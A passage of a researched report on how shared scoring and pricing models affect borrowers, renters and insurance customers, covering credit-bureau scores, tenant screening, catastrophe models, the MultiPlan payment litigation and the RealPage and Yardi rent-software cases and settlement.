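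The credit bureaus may soon face more competition too. According to *Pulte* (Sinnock, 2026), the director of the federal housing finance regulator has called them "cartel-like" and is considering letting lenders buy reports from two bureaus instead of three. The bureaus' trade group replies that they operate legally and that using three reports protects the industry.

Using two credit reports instead of three could make lenders' errors more varied but also more common. Fannie Mae normally uses the middle of a borrower's three scores. Suppose the scores are 700, 700 and 620, and the 620 comes from one bureau's mistake. The middle score is 700, so the mistake doesn't affect any lender's decision. If each lender instead bought two reports and used the lower score, two of the three possible pairs would include the 620. Lenders using those pairs would misjudge the borrower, while lenders using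 the third pair would not.

The outcome would depend on how the scores were combined and who chose the bureaus. Finkelstein reports a Bank of America Securities analysis in which using two bureaus raised consumers' scores under either model. That would make sense if lenders could pick the two most favourable reports.

### Thin files and noisy scores

A *thin file* is a credit file with few accounts or a short history. Scores based on thin files are less reliable because they use little data, so a single missed payment can be mistaken for a pattern of missed payments.

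Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly Is Noise?* that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers. They attribute this mainly to the limited information in those borrowers' files, not to badly fitted formulas. In their model of the US mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

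Albanesi and Vamossy attribute more of the problem to the formula. Using data on a million US households from 2004 to 2015, they compared a widely used credit score with a machine-learning model that uses the same kind of credit-bureau information. Both predicted whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. In pairs of one person who fell that far behind and one who didn't, the standard score ranked the two correctly about 85% of the time, and the machine-learning model about 91%.

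By one measure, the standard score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that didn't match their actual chance of default. The share was 26% in superprime, the best category, but 47% in subprime and 70% in near prime, the category just above subprime. About 22% of subprime borrowers had a default rate of roughly 22%, typical of near-prime borrowers, instead of 44%. Subprime borrowers made up 21% of the population, so this error affected nearly 5% of consumers in the data.

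A better score might not get all these people loans, because a 22% chance of serious arrears within two years is still high and many mortgage lenders would refuse a borrower with that risk. The data also end before VantageScore 4.0 came out, so they can't show how accurate the newest scores are.

The machine-learning model helped young, low-income and minority borrowers most. Credit files don't record race, so Albanesi and Vamossy relied on where people lived. One likely reason for the pattern is that being new to credit counted against people more in the standard score. The length of a person's credit history explained 15% of the variation in that score, compared with 8% in the machine-learning model's rankings.

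Albanesi and Vamossy present their results as contrary to Blattner and Nelson's, but both could be partly right. A better formula can extract more information from a file with little credit history, but predictions from that file can still be less certain than those from a fuller one. A different score based on the same file therefore helps a refused borrower only if the problem is the formula rather than the limited data.

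A hypothetical example shows why errors in the file repeatedly affect the same people. Suppose 2% of good borrowers with thick files and 20% of those with thin files have a file so misleading that every lender refuses them. Each lender also refuses 5% of the remaining good borrowers through unrelated mistakes of its own.

| Good borrowers | Refused by one lender | Refused by all three lenders |
|---|---|---|
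| Thick files | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Thin files | 24% | 20% |

When the first lender refuses them, about 70% of borrowers with thick credit files get a loan by trying two more lenders, compared with only 17% of those with thin files. Even if each lender eliminated the mistakes of its own procedures, 20% of good borrowers with thin files would still get no loan.

Albanesi and Vamossy cite a 2016 federal estimate that 11% of consumers have no credit score, a problem concentrated among young, low-income and minority people. Every lender that requires a score will turn these consumers away, without any model misjudging them.

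### Tenant screening

Much less is known about renting. The best-documented dispute over a tenant-screening score is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a class action that renters brought in Massachusetts in 2022. SafeRent sells landlords a score meant to predict whether an applicant will be a good tenant. The two women who led the case were Black and used housing vouchers, through which a public agency pays much of the rent directly to the landlord.

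The renters said the score included debts unrelated to rent but left out the voucher. One of the women, Mary Louis, had many years of good landlord references, but the management company refused to reconsider. The renters argued that the score unlawfully disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing.

In November 2024 the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores for applicants with housing vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score for those applicants. The change applied nationwide, so one agreement altered what many landlords saw about these applicants, which a court order against a single landlord couldn't have done.

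The case shows how one omission in a shared score can affect many landlords' decisions. If the score leaves out the voucher, every landlord who relies on it gets the same incomplete information, even if they choose different cutoffs. The case ended before trial, so no court decided how well the score predicted missed rent. The case also did not establish how often several landlords refused the same person. Louis eventually found another apartment, which news reports described as more expensive.

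There appear to be no reliable public figures on how many landlords in a given city use the same screening company. Researchers studying rent-setting software lacked similar figures, so they compiled lists of customers by hand, but nobody seems to have done this for screening.

A vendor's market share would also be an imperfect guide to how often renters are refused repeatedly. Landlords who use the same vendor may ask for different checks and apply different cutoffs, so their decisions may vary more. Even if two landlords use different vendors, both may learn of the same eviction case, because both vendors collect court records. The filing can appear in both reports even if the tenant won. To measure repeated refusals, researchers would need to link each renter's applications across landlords and find out what each landlord knew.

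### When lenders tighten together

Timing affects how long a borrower keeps being refused. Lenders become stricter in most recessions because more people lose their jobs and fall behind on payments, and they would do so even without a shared model. Similar models might also raise the estimated risk of the same borrowers at the same time.

Suppose three lenders use the same model and accept anyone whose estimated risk of default is below 5%. After unemployment rises, an update to the model raises its estimate for one group of borrowers from 4% to 6%. All three lenders stop lending to that group on the same day. If each lender had its own model and updated it on its own schedule, some of those borrowers could probably still get a loan for a few more months.

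Sharing a score could also make downturns less severe for borrowers, because it eases the winner's curse that can lead lenders with separate assessments to tighten further. So theory alone doesn't settle whether shared models make downturns worse for borrowers.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warns in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that lenders may end up with the same models and data because they copy each other, because few good options exist, or because vendors don't disclose what their models were trained on. A shock could then affect the group of lenders using the same models "as if it were a single institution". Models built to similar risk standards could also make lending more sensitive to booms and slumps. The Board describes no episode in which shared AI models caused lenders to tighten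 lending at the same time, and it acknowledges that regulators have little consistent data on how firms use AI.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how a flaw in a widely used model could lead many lenders to underestimate the same risks and lend too cheaply. When the loans went bad, the losses would force lenders to cut back. Borrowers would first find credit too easy to get and later too hard. The Bank compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced risk. The crisis is evidence that shared misjudgments can do great damage, but not that AI makes them more likely. The Bank also wrote that the use of AI in credit risk management overall was "still in its infancy".

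A year later, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reported little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as whom to lend to, partly because firms found it too unpredictable. By "advanced" the Committee meant systems such as complex deep learning, language models and agents, so the finding does not cover ordinary credit scores or the simpler machine-learning models that some lenders already use. The Committee expected the risks to grow as adoption increased.

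The same record describes how many UK lenders withdrew mortgage products at once after the start of the conflict in the Middle East, reducing the number on offer from about 8,500 to 7,000. The Committee attributes this to a jump in the market interest rates that lenders use to price fixed-rate mortgages, and it found no sign that banks were restricting lending to protect their capital. Lenders with different models would have faced the same rise in rates, so a simultaneous withdrawal is weak evidence of shared models.

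According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), banks were still supplying credit to households and businesses as of July despite the worse economic outlook. The report also warns that AI systems could lead firms to behave alike when trading in financial markets, but it does not extend this warning to lending.

There is some evidence from the United States that a widely used credit score can fail for many lenders at the same time. Albanesi and Vamossy found that the standard score became notably less accurate during the 2007–2009 crisis, while their own model's accuracy stayed stable. They also cite earlier research in which mortgage delinquencies rose sharply among people with high scores. But in those cases the score made borrowers look safer than they were, so the shared mistake was to lend to them. No published study appears to have compared lenders that used the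 same model with lenders that didn't during the same downturn, which would be necessary to measure how much shared models add to the ordinary tightening of credit.

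## Shared models in insurance

Insurers pooled data long before landlords or lenders did, because a single firm rarely sees enough losses to price rare events. Suppose each house has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious fire in a year. An insurer that covers 4,000 houses expects eight fires a year but will often see five or eleven by chance, so premiums based on one year's claims could easily be a third too high or too low. A shared database of 400,000 houses would expect 800 fires, and chance would typically move that number by only 28, or 3.5%.

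Pooling past claims works less well for hurricanes, wildfires and earthquakes. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) explains that averages are reliable when losses are small and unrelated. A catastrophe damages thousands of houses at once, and the worst ones are too rare for claims records to show how often they happen. Insurers therefore buy models that simulate catastrophes.

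### From loss costs to roof scores

The oldest shared tool is the *advisory loss cost*, an estimate of what claims will cost for a certain kind of property in a certain place. ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk, is the main US source and compiles claims data from many insurers. Small insurers depend on it most, since the largest have plenty of claims data of their own. No reliable public count of its users exists.

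Each insurer multiplies the loss cost by its own factor to cover expenses and profit. If the loss cost for a house is $800, an insurer with a factor of 1.5 charges $1,200 and one with a factor of 1.35 charges $1,080. Insurers still compete through the factor, unlike landlords who accept a recommended final rent. But if ISO raises the loss cost by 10%, both premiums rise by 10% unless an insurer changes its factor. Until about 1990, ISO published advisory rates that included expenses and profit, but it stopped under antitrust pressure from state officials.

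*Catastrophe models* simulate thousands of years of storms or fires and estimate the damage to each insured building. The three established vendors are RMS (now owned by Moody's), AIR (now part of Verisk) and EQECAT (now part of Cotality, formerly CoreLogic). According to a Bermuda regulator's report that Heinrich and colleagues quote, the three "practically control the entire catastrophe modelling sector". The regulator's surveys of Bermuda's insurers and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, found that the share relying on a single vendor rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. The share using all three fell from 21% to zero. In 2017, 81% used RMS, either alone or with AIR. These figures are old and cover only one insurance centre. Newer vendors such as Karen Clark & Company now compete in the United States.

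Credit-based insurance scores, which FICO, LexisNexis and TransUnion sell, are more widespread. FICO has estimated that about 85% of home insurers use them where state law allows. California, Maryland and Massachusetts don't allow them for home insurance. The scores are calculated from the same credit files that lenders use, so one wrong entry can raise the price of both a mortgage and the insurance it requires.

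The newest tools score a property from aerial photographs, which software checks for worn or patched roofs, overhanging trees and debris in the yard. Cape Analytics, Nearmap, ZestyAI and Verisk sell such scores, but there are no reliable public figures on how many insurers use them. An insurer that buys different tools for different tasks may still depend on one company. Moody's, which already owned RMS, bought Cape Analytics in 2025, and Verisk sells loss costs, catastrophe models and roof scores.

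### When a model raises the risk of an area

Suppose five of the six home insurers in a county use the same wildfire model, and a new version raises the expected yearly loss per house from $1,000 to $1,500. The five insurers' premiums no longer cover their expected losses. The model also predicts larger losses in a very bad year, so they need more capital or more reinsurance. If reinsurers use the same model, they charge more, and the sixth insurer has to pay the higher price even though its own model shows no change.

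The insurers then ask the state for permission to raise premiums. If the regulator refuses or takes a year to decide, an insurer can limit its losses only by covering fewer houses, so it turns away new customers or declines to renew existing policies.

The sixth insurer could take on the people the others dropped, but a single fire could ruin it if too many of the houses it insured were in one county. The winner's curse, which makes lenders wary of applicants whom others have refused, is another reason for it to stop accepting customers too.

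A buyer who needs a mortgage can't complete the purchase without home insurance. Owners who lose their cover can often turn to a state-organized insurer of last resort, which usually charges more for less protection. If they find no cover, their mortgage lender buys a policy, typically an expensive one, and bills them for it.

Buyers who do find insurance may have to borrow less, because lenders count the premium as part of the monthly housing cost. An extra $3,000 a year in premiums is $250 a month, which would otherwise support about $40,000 of borrowing over 30 years at 6.5% interest. A revision to one model can make mortgages harder to get even if no lender changes its standards.

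### A shared mistake or a correct warning?

As with the UK mortgage withdrawals, insurers might all pull back at once without sharing a model if the risk really has risen and each insurer notices it independently.

There is good evidence that insurers respond to risk, but less evidence that they judge it correctly. US Treasury figures for 2018–2022 show that homeowners in the fifth of ZIP codes with the highest expected losses from climate-related disasters paid about 80% more for insurance than those in the lowest fifth, and insurers declined to renew their policies about 80% more often. But the expected losses came from a federal risk model, so the figures show that insurers and the government broadly agree about which places are dangerous, though both could be wrong about the same places.

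In 2006, after two destructive hurricane seasons, RMS stopped basing its main estimate on long-run average hurricane activity and switched to a forecast for the next five years. RMS said the change raised expected insured losses by about 40% on average in Florida and along the Gulf Coast. The houses had not changed, so the increase came from a new judgment about the weather. No major hurricane struck the US mainland after the revision until 2017.

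That doesn't prove RMS was wrong, because such a long gap was very unlikely even under the older, lower estimates. AIR and EQECAT also released short-term forecasts, so this episode doesn't separate RMS's influence from that of a view other vendors shared.

Insurers can also withdraw for other reasons, as they did in California. State Farm stopped accepting new home insurance applications there in May 2023. At the time, California did not let insurers use catastrophe models to set their overall charge for wildfire risk, or pass on the cost of reinsurance. An insurer that expected losses to rise could not charge for them, so it had a reason to leave regardless of which model it used. Fires around Los Angeles destroyed more than 16,000 buildings in January 2025, so the insurers' pessimism about the state doesn't look like a modelling error, although they may have misjudged particular neighbourhoods.

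Vendors update their models on different dates, which allows a better test. If insurers using one vendor's model cut back in an area just after an update, while insurers using other models did not, the update probably caused it. Researchers could use claims from later years to check whether the update was right. They would need to know which version of which model each insurer used, but insurers often keep their underwriting rules confidential. No published study appears to have made this comparison for home insurance.

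### When a shared model is too optimistic

Research on shared insurance models has focused on the opposite mistake, in which a model underestimates risk and many insurers charge too little. An early account of the problem is *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and the insurer Amlin launched it in November 2015, and its contributors included employees of RMS and AIR, a Bank of England actuary, and academics.

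The white paper defines systemic risk as risk that comes from how the parts of a system interact, even when each part works well by itself. It compares insurance with the market for mortgage-backed investments before 2008, where nearly everyone used similar models because credit rating agencies had made them standard. It recommends that the industry test what would happen if a major model had a serious flaw, and keep a variety of models in use. The working party also designed a scorecard that insurers can use to check whether their practices add to the risk. The paper doesn't measure how much harm shared models have done.

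Heinrich and colleagues later tested the idea in a simulation. The simulated insurers collect premiums, buy reinsurance and use one of several imperfect models to decide which risks to accept. Catastrophes strike at random, and an insurer that can't pay its claims goes bankrupt. The researchers varied how many different models were in use and ran the simulation hundreds of times, each covering 333 years. With too few models, more insurers defaulted, more claims went unpaid and the industry earned less. Reinsurance reduced the problem but didn't remove it. It also gave bankruptcies another way to spread, since a failed reinsurer can't pay the insurers that depend on it.

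The simulation is good evidence that the mechanism can work. How much the mechanism matters in practice depends on how similar real models' errors are, which a simulation can't determine.

Heinrich and colleagues recommend that different insurers use different models, and note that an insurer improves its estimates by combining several. These two practices can conflict. Suppose the true yearly loss is $1,000 per house, and an insurer fails if its estimate is more than 20% too low. One model estimates $700 and another $1,000. If half the insurers use each model, half fail, but if they all average the two, they all use $850 and survive. Now suppose the first model estimates only $500. Insurers that average the two all use $750, so all of them fail instead of half. Combining models protects insurers from moderate errors, but if they all combine the same ones, a large error can make them all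 fail.

Regulation can reduce the variety of models insurers use. Heinrich and colleagues argue that European rules requiring insurers to use certified risk models have pushed them towards a few large vendors. The European insurance supervisor has said it is exploring open-source catastrophe models for its own calculations, according to *Cat models story*. It also cautions that the quality of models matters as well as their number.

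If insurers share an over-optimistic model, insurance would be cheap and easy to get until a disaster, then expensive and scarce. Borrowers go through the same cycle when their lenders share such a model. Some insurers may also be unable to pay claims in full.

### MultiPlan and payments to doctors

The largest US litigation over shared software in insurance concerns what health insurers pay for care, not the premiums they charge. MultiPlan, renamed Claritev in 2025, recommends how much insurers should pay *out-of-network* doctors and hospitals, which have not agreed prices with the insurer in advance. The insurers sharing this pricing tool are buyers, so coordination would push prices down.

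The most detailed judicial account is *Case Management Order No. 14* (Kennelly, 2025), in which a federal judge in Illinois let the main antitrust claims proceed. At that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that they are true.

Insurers used to base payments on what doctors in an area usually charged for a service, and typically offered 80% to 90% of that. From 1998 the insurer UnitedHealth owned the main database of these charges, Ingenix. Doctors found the resulting rates too low, and patients often had to pay the difference. After an investigation by New York's attorney general, UnitedHealth agreed in 2009 to close Ingenix and help pay for an independent replacement, FAIR Health. UnitedHealth and several competitors had to use FAIR Health for at least five years.

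As those obligations ended, insurers moved to MultiPlan. Its program, Data iSight, calculates a payment from the provider's costs and the median payment for similar services. These payments tend to be lower than FAIR Health's. Insurers can set their own upper and lower limits. MultiPlan also negotiates with the doctor, who must promise not to bill the patient for the rest. MultiPlan had contracts with more than 700 insurers and plan administrators, including the 15 largest, and in 2019 it processed over 80% of out-of-network payments.

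The plaintiffs allege that insurers used MultiPlan to agree on low payments. An insurer that pays much less than its competitors risks losing customers, because doctors may refuse to treat its patients. If all insurers cut payments together, patients have no better insurer to switch to. In one email that the plaintiffs cite, a MultiPlan executive offered to bring United "back into alignment with its primary competitor group". MultiPlan's documents also described the limits its customers typically chose, such as never paying more than 250% of the government's Medicare rate for hospital stays.

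The defendants reply that every insurer wants to pay less, so each had its own reason to buy the service. They add that insurers can customize or ignore the recommendations. Claritev says it doesn't set payment rates or make final payment decisions, according to *What to know about MultiPlan's litigation saga* in Becker's. The timing gives the defendants some support, because Cigna began using Data iSight in April 2015, before its main competitors. The defendants also say the plaintiffs offered little evidence that early users lost members. Kennelly answered that doctors and patients take time to notice low payments, and that other large insurers had signed up by about 2016.

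Kennelly was not persuaded that Data iSight pooled insurers' nonpublic data, because MultiPlan had stated in its own papers that the tool used public data. He allowed the claim to proceed partly because MultiPlan allegedly passed sensitive information between insurers in meetings and documents. This part of the case would be much the same if MultiPlan had calculated payments by hand.

The insurers also argued that lower payments save patients money. Kennelly held that this cannot excuse price fixing. The effect on patients is uncertain. Low payments may reduce premiums, but they may also drive some doctors out of business, as the plaintiffs allege.

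Other courts disagree about similar claims. In a case against MultiPlan's competitor Zelis and five insurers, Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, followed part of Kennelly's reasoning and let the claim proceed. But in February 2026, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a doctors' group's suit against UnitedHealthcare. According to the *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), which the Zelis defendants filed, the court called working with a vendor to offer lower payments a "run-of-the-mill business practice". A California judge dismissed a case against MultiPlan in 2024, ruling that reimbursement rates were not prices that could be fixed under the state's antitrust law.

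No court has yet decided whether MultiPlan's customers had an agreement. In June 2026 Kennelly refused to let the defendants argue that doctors' own improper billing should bar the doctors' claims, and allowed some plaintiffs to add 17 insurers as defendants. The parties are preparing 36 test cases, with trials projected for early 2028, according to *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers*, by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. HFMA reports that the plaintiffs say their damages may exceed $100 billion, which antitrust law would triple.

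Arizona's attorney general sued MultiPlan and eight insurers separately in June 2026. The following month, *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"* (Romero, 2026) reported on a complaint alleging that the effects reached insurers that never used MultiPlan. This is plausible in theory because an insurer can pay less without losing doctors if its competitors already pay less.

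### The antitrust exemption

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives home and car insurers an antitrust defence that landlords lack. It exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that state law regulates it. Congress passed the Act after the Supreme Court ruled in 1944 that federal antitrust law applied to insurers. The exemption lets insurers pool claims data and set some rates jointly where the state oversees them.

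The federal antitrust exemption for insurance doesn't protect boycotts, coercion or intimidation, and states can still apply their own antitrust laws. Courts also interpret the "business of insurance" narrowly. They ask whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and customer, and whether only insurance companies take part. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that an insurer's price agreements with pharmacies fell outside the exemption because they reduced the insurer's costs and did not spread risk. Payments to out-of-network doctors may fall outside it for the same reason.

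Congress largely removed the exemption for health insurance in January 2021. Health insurers may still share historical claims data, develop standard policy forms and do some joint actuarial work. The defendants in the MultiPlan case did not rely on the exemption in the arguments that Kennelly considered.

The antitrust exemption's coverage of newer tools in home insurance is less clear. A pool of past fire claims is close to what Congress meant to exempt. A technology company that scores roofs is not an insurer, so its contracts are less likely to count as the business of insurance. But home insurers need the exemption only if they have an agreement that antitrust law would otherwise forbid, and they may not have one if each buys the same roof score independently.

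### State rules on AI models

Because the exemption depends on state regulation, states do most of the oversight of insurers' models. Their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which individual states can issue to their insurers. The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI and to check the tools they buy from vendors. It is guidance and creates no new law, but it reminds insurers that existing laws against unfair discrimination still apply. About half the states had adopted it by the end of 2025.

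In 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners drafted questions for examiners to find out where an insurer uses AI, which systems pose the most risk and what data they use. About a dozen states piloted them in 2026. In October 2025 Colorado extended its binding rules on algorithms and outside data, which already covered life insurers, to car and health insurers.

These measures apply to one insurer at a time, so they wouldn't reveal that several insurers refuse the same houses because of the same photograph. The NAIC has been working on a framework for overseeing outside vendors of data and models, which could let regulators examine a shared tool once for all the insurers that use it.

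A few states already review catastrophe models directly. Florida has had an expert commission to review hurricane models since the 1990s. California began allowing catastrophe models in wildfire pricing around the start of 2025 and completed its first reviews of such models that year. In return, insurers that use them must commit to covering more homes in areas with a high risk of fire, so California's rules address access to insurance as well as model accuracy.

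## What the rent-software lawsuits revealed and how they ended

Landlords have no antitrust exemption like the one for insurers, so renters and governments could sue over pricing software. The lawsuits uncovered evidence that economists can't get from rents alone: internal emails, training slides, employees' testimony and, in one case, source code.

The most informative source on RealPage is the Department of Justice's January 2025 complaint, which presents one side's argument. The emails and testimony it quotes are good evidence of what people at RealPage and its customers wrote and said, although the Department chose the quotations. The complaint also alleges that RealPage and the landlords unlawfully agreed to share data and align rents, but RealPage has never admitted this.

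### How rivals' data reached the software

RealPage pooled its customers' lease data, but an antitrust case also depends on whether the customers knew their data would help price their competitors' apartments. A revenue management director at Greystar, the largest US landlord, testified that Greystar and competing landlords had agreed with RealPage to share their data, which went into a single pool.

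RealPage also made more than 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about occupancy, discounts and actual rents for each floor plan. These market surveys covered over 11 million apartments, including some whose landlords used no RealPage product. According to the complaint, the landlords knew they were giving RealPage nonpublic information.

If a building had too little leasing history, the software could use data from a similar building in the area. One of the largest landlords did this at over 80% of its properties. The Department argues that competitors who use data from the same buildings will get similar estimates of demand, and therefore similar rents. That is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily mean the rents will be higher.

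Some people in the business saw a legal risk. In a 2018 training slide, RealPage told users of LRO, who mostly entered competitors' rents themselves, that it couldn't update those rents for them because that "could be considered price collusion". YieldStar was already using competitors' signed rents, though it didn't show landlords the individual leases. The slide is awkward for RealPage, but an employee's opinion doesn't determine whether the practice was illegal.

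### Limits on rent cuts

The complaint's most informative passages describe rules that overrode the software's own calculations. One was the floor based on competitors' lowest rents.

The earlier example of two buildings on one street shows how such a floor could work. Both landlords charge $933 when demand falls from 100 to 90. If only one landlord lowers its rent, it earns the most by charging $883, about $23,360 a month. It would earn less, $23,110, with a floor that kept its rent at $933. But if neither landlord has a floor and both lower their rents, competition brings the rent down to $867 and each earns $21,780. A floor at $933 for both therefore raises each landlord's monthly profit by about $1,330. The actual floor was less rigid, because managers could override recommendations and landlords without the software could cut their rents.

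Another rule, *revenue protection*, applied when the software predicted that a building would miss its occupancy target. The software lowered the target and then calculated the rent that would earn the most from fewer leases. In June 2023 a landlord with many empty apartments complained that "something in your model is broken". RealPage explained that the software predicted more revenue from leasing fewer apartments at higher rents.

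A landlord acting alone might sensibly make the same choice. A case from May 2022 is harder to explain that way. The software found that no rent above the competitors' minimum would fill enough apartments, so it tried to lease fewer. A RealPage data scientist said of revenue protection that "the model really wants to reduce rent but is prevented from doing so".

Under a third rule, the *governor*, the software recommended today's best rent if it calculated that this rent would bring in more revenue than yesterday's. If today's best rent would bring in less, the software recommended the recent average instead.

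*Sold-out mode* began when a floor plan reached its leasing target, even if some apartments were still empty. Until 2022, it raised the recommended rent to 95% of the highest rent the building had recently achieved for that floor plan. RealPage then changed the rule to use the highest rent among competitors. If the building's recent maximum was $1,500 and the highest competitor rent was $1,800, the recommendation would have been $1,425 under the old rule and $1,800 under the new one. RealPage later considered changing the rule again because it made rents volatile.

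These rules are better evidence of joint-profit recommendations than RealPage's slogan that "a rising tide raises all ships" is. A vendor could have an innocent reason to limit rent cuts, since a forecast based on one bad week might otherwise cause a large one, and the software also capped some increases at 5%. But a concern about bad forecasts would justify similar limits in both directions, and it wouldn't require tying a building's rent to its competitors' rents. How much the rules raised rents depends on how often they changed a recommendation and how often managers accepted the result.

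### Persuading landlords to accept

RealPage pressed landlords to let the software accept its own rent recommendations automatically. It instructed staff setting up new customers to confirm that automatic acceptance was on. If a landlord objected, advisers suggested turning it on with a limit of 0%, so that it would never change a rent. They then only had to persuade the landlord to raise the limit. An internal training document described the long-term aim as customers who would "accept all recommendations".

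Landlords who bought RealPage's advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth, not occupancy, and to adjust leasing agents' commissions to support that goal. In each of at least 683 ZIP codes, one RealPage adviser was responsible for buildings managed by different landlords. That adviser could influence rents at potentially competing buildings, but this doesn't prove that any adviser coordinated those rents.

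RealPage told its customers to stop offering concessions, which are discounts such as a free month's rent. One of its presentations showed that the share of apartments with concessions fell from about 30% in 2013 to under 15% in 2023. Strong demand during much of that period probably explains some of the fall.

### What competing landlords told each other

Some of the most damaging evidence comes from landlords' conversations with each other and has little to do with algorithms. RealPage held monthly meetings for customers, many of whom competed with each other. During one in May 2021, people from fifteen landlords used the group chat to share their plans for renewal increases and concessions. A Willow Bridge representative asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation? :)". A representative of another landlord, LivCor, testified that similar discussions took place many times between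 early 2020 and mid-2022.

Landlords also contacted each other directly. In 2018 Greystar gave Willow Bridge its standard settings for automatic acceptance. In 2020 executives at Camden and LivCor told each other how much they were raising rents on renewals, and Camden then raised its cap on increases to match LivCor's gains. In Minnesota, property managers at Greystar and Cushman & Wakefield kept trading information after hearing that a colleague elsewhere had withheld it because of "price fixing laws".

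Landlords who discuss their plans could raise rents together without any software, so these conversations make the software's own contribution harder to judge. They might also explain why Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint-profit pricing among users of the same product, even LRO, but not between users of different products. RealPage held separate meetings for LRO users and for users of its other programs, and similar meetings in earlier years could have produced that pattern. But the meetings the Department describes date from 2020 onwards, while the pattern comes from 2009–2017, and another company owned LRO for most of that period.

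In late 2022, after press reports about its software, RealPage began warning participants not to discuss prices or pricing strategies at these meetings.

### RealPage's defence

RealPage maintains that a building's own rents and vacancies matter most in its recommendations. RealPage lawyer Stephen Weissman told ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted many of the lawsuits, that the company believes the way it uses data has reduced rents and vacancies and strengthened competition.

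Doane and colleagues' theory allows for that possibility, but Calder-Wang and Kim's rent data fit it only during the 2009 recession, not during the recovery that followed.

Some of the Department's quotations are also consistent with independent pricing. In 2023 the software recommended increases for a building that had too many vacancies while competitors were cutting their rents. A RealPage executive explained that demand there wouldn't change much at the higher rent. A landlord who believed this would raise the rent out of self-interest alone. Another landlord told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25% in eleven months and brought its competitors' rents up too. RealPage called this a great case study, but one landlord's account isn't enough to separate the software's effect from that of a strong market.

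### Why Yardi won

Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, faced a similar class action in California, *Mach v. Yardi*. On October 6, 2025, Judge Michael Markman ruled for Yardi and two landlords without a trial, according to the order included in the Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Final Judgment*.

The renters had alleged a "give to get" arrangement, in which landlords supplied confidential data so that Yardi's program, Revenue IQ, could use the combined data to set rents for all of them. Both sides agreed to investigate this claim first, and Yardi handed over the program's source code. The code showed that Revenue IQ could not use one customer's confidential rents to recommend rents to another.

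Revenue IQ did use information about competitors. Landlords typically chose three to five comparable properties for each type of apartment, and Yardi had callers pose as prospective renters to find out what those properties charged. An optional feature also predicted how many apartments a building would soon have available, by applying nationwide trends, based partly on price data, to the building's own figures.

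Markman considered the undercover calls almost the opposite of the alleged scheme. If Yardi had to trick landlords into revealing their rents, the landlords hadn't agreed to share them. RealPage's callers asked landlords who allegedly knew where the information was going. Both companies' calls might produce the same rent information, but only RealPage's could help to prove an agreement.

The renters then argued that sharing data wasn't essential, because the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt a common pricing program. Markman found no evidence that the landlords had agreed with each other to adopt it. Each had licensed the software from Yardi, and buying the same software as a competitor doesn't by itself break antitrust law. He drew on *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels. The appeals court said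 the result would be different if competing hotels agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations.

The design of Yardi's software decided the case because it left the plaintiffs without the main evidence of an agreement. RealPage's contracts and the Greystar testimony could support a claim that landlords knowingly shared data for competitors' benefit, but Yardi's licences and code could not. Yardi had lost earlier rulings, when judges were assessing only the plaintiffs' allegations and the evidence was not yet in. Markman had refused to dismiss the case at the outset, and in 2024 a federal judge in Washington let a similar case, *Duffy v. Yardi*, proceed.

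Markman did not decide whether Revenue IQ raised rents. The distinction that protected Yardi in court may matter less to tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of joint-profit pricing among users of LRO, where landlords chose which competitors to compare themselves with, as they did with Revenue IQ.

### The federal settlement with RealPage

The Department and RealPage proposed their settlement on November 24, 2025. By May 1, 2026, the government was defending it against criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge in North Carolina had approved it by May 19 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

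The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes between training a model, which teaches it general patterns, and running it to recommend a rent for a particular building.

| Feature | As the Department described it | Under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' nonpublic data when recommending a rent | Used every night | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Competitors' nonpublic data in training | Included recent leases | At least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
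| Local patterns learned from that data | Not limited | No finer than a state for three existing models, or the whole country for any others |
| Market surveys | Over 50,000 calls a month | No new surveys for pricing |
| Automatic acceptance | Came with default limits | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Floor | Based on competitors' lowest rents | Landlords must be able to let recommendations go as far below the market range as above it |
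| Revenue protection | Reduced the number of apartments to lease | Banned |
| Governor | Favoured increases | Equal limits on increases and decreases, which the landlord chooses |
| Sold-out mode | Used competitors' highest rent | Can use only the building's own information |

The age limit keeps the models from learning what competitors are charging now. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that leases usually last 12 months and only about 7% run longer, so RealPage may treat lease data at least 16 months old as no longer current. The geographic limit keeps a model from learning from competitors' old leases that renters in a particular neighbourhood tolerate large increases, and then applying that there. RealPage may use competitors' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether tenants will renew after receiving an offer.

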